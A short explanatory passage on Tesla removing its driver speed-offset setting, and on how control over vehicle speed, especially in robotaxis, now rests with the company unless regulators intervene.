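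Since Tesla removed its speed setting, drivers can no longer tell the car in advance how far above the limit it may go, although they can still brake or take over and are still the ones ticketed for speeding. Robotaxi passengers have even less control, so the company decides how fast the car drives past a school unless a regulator steps in.
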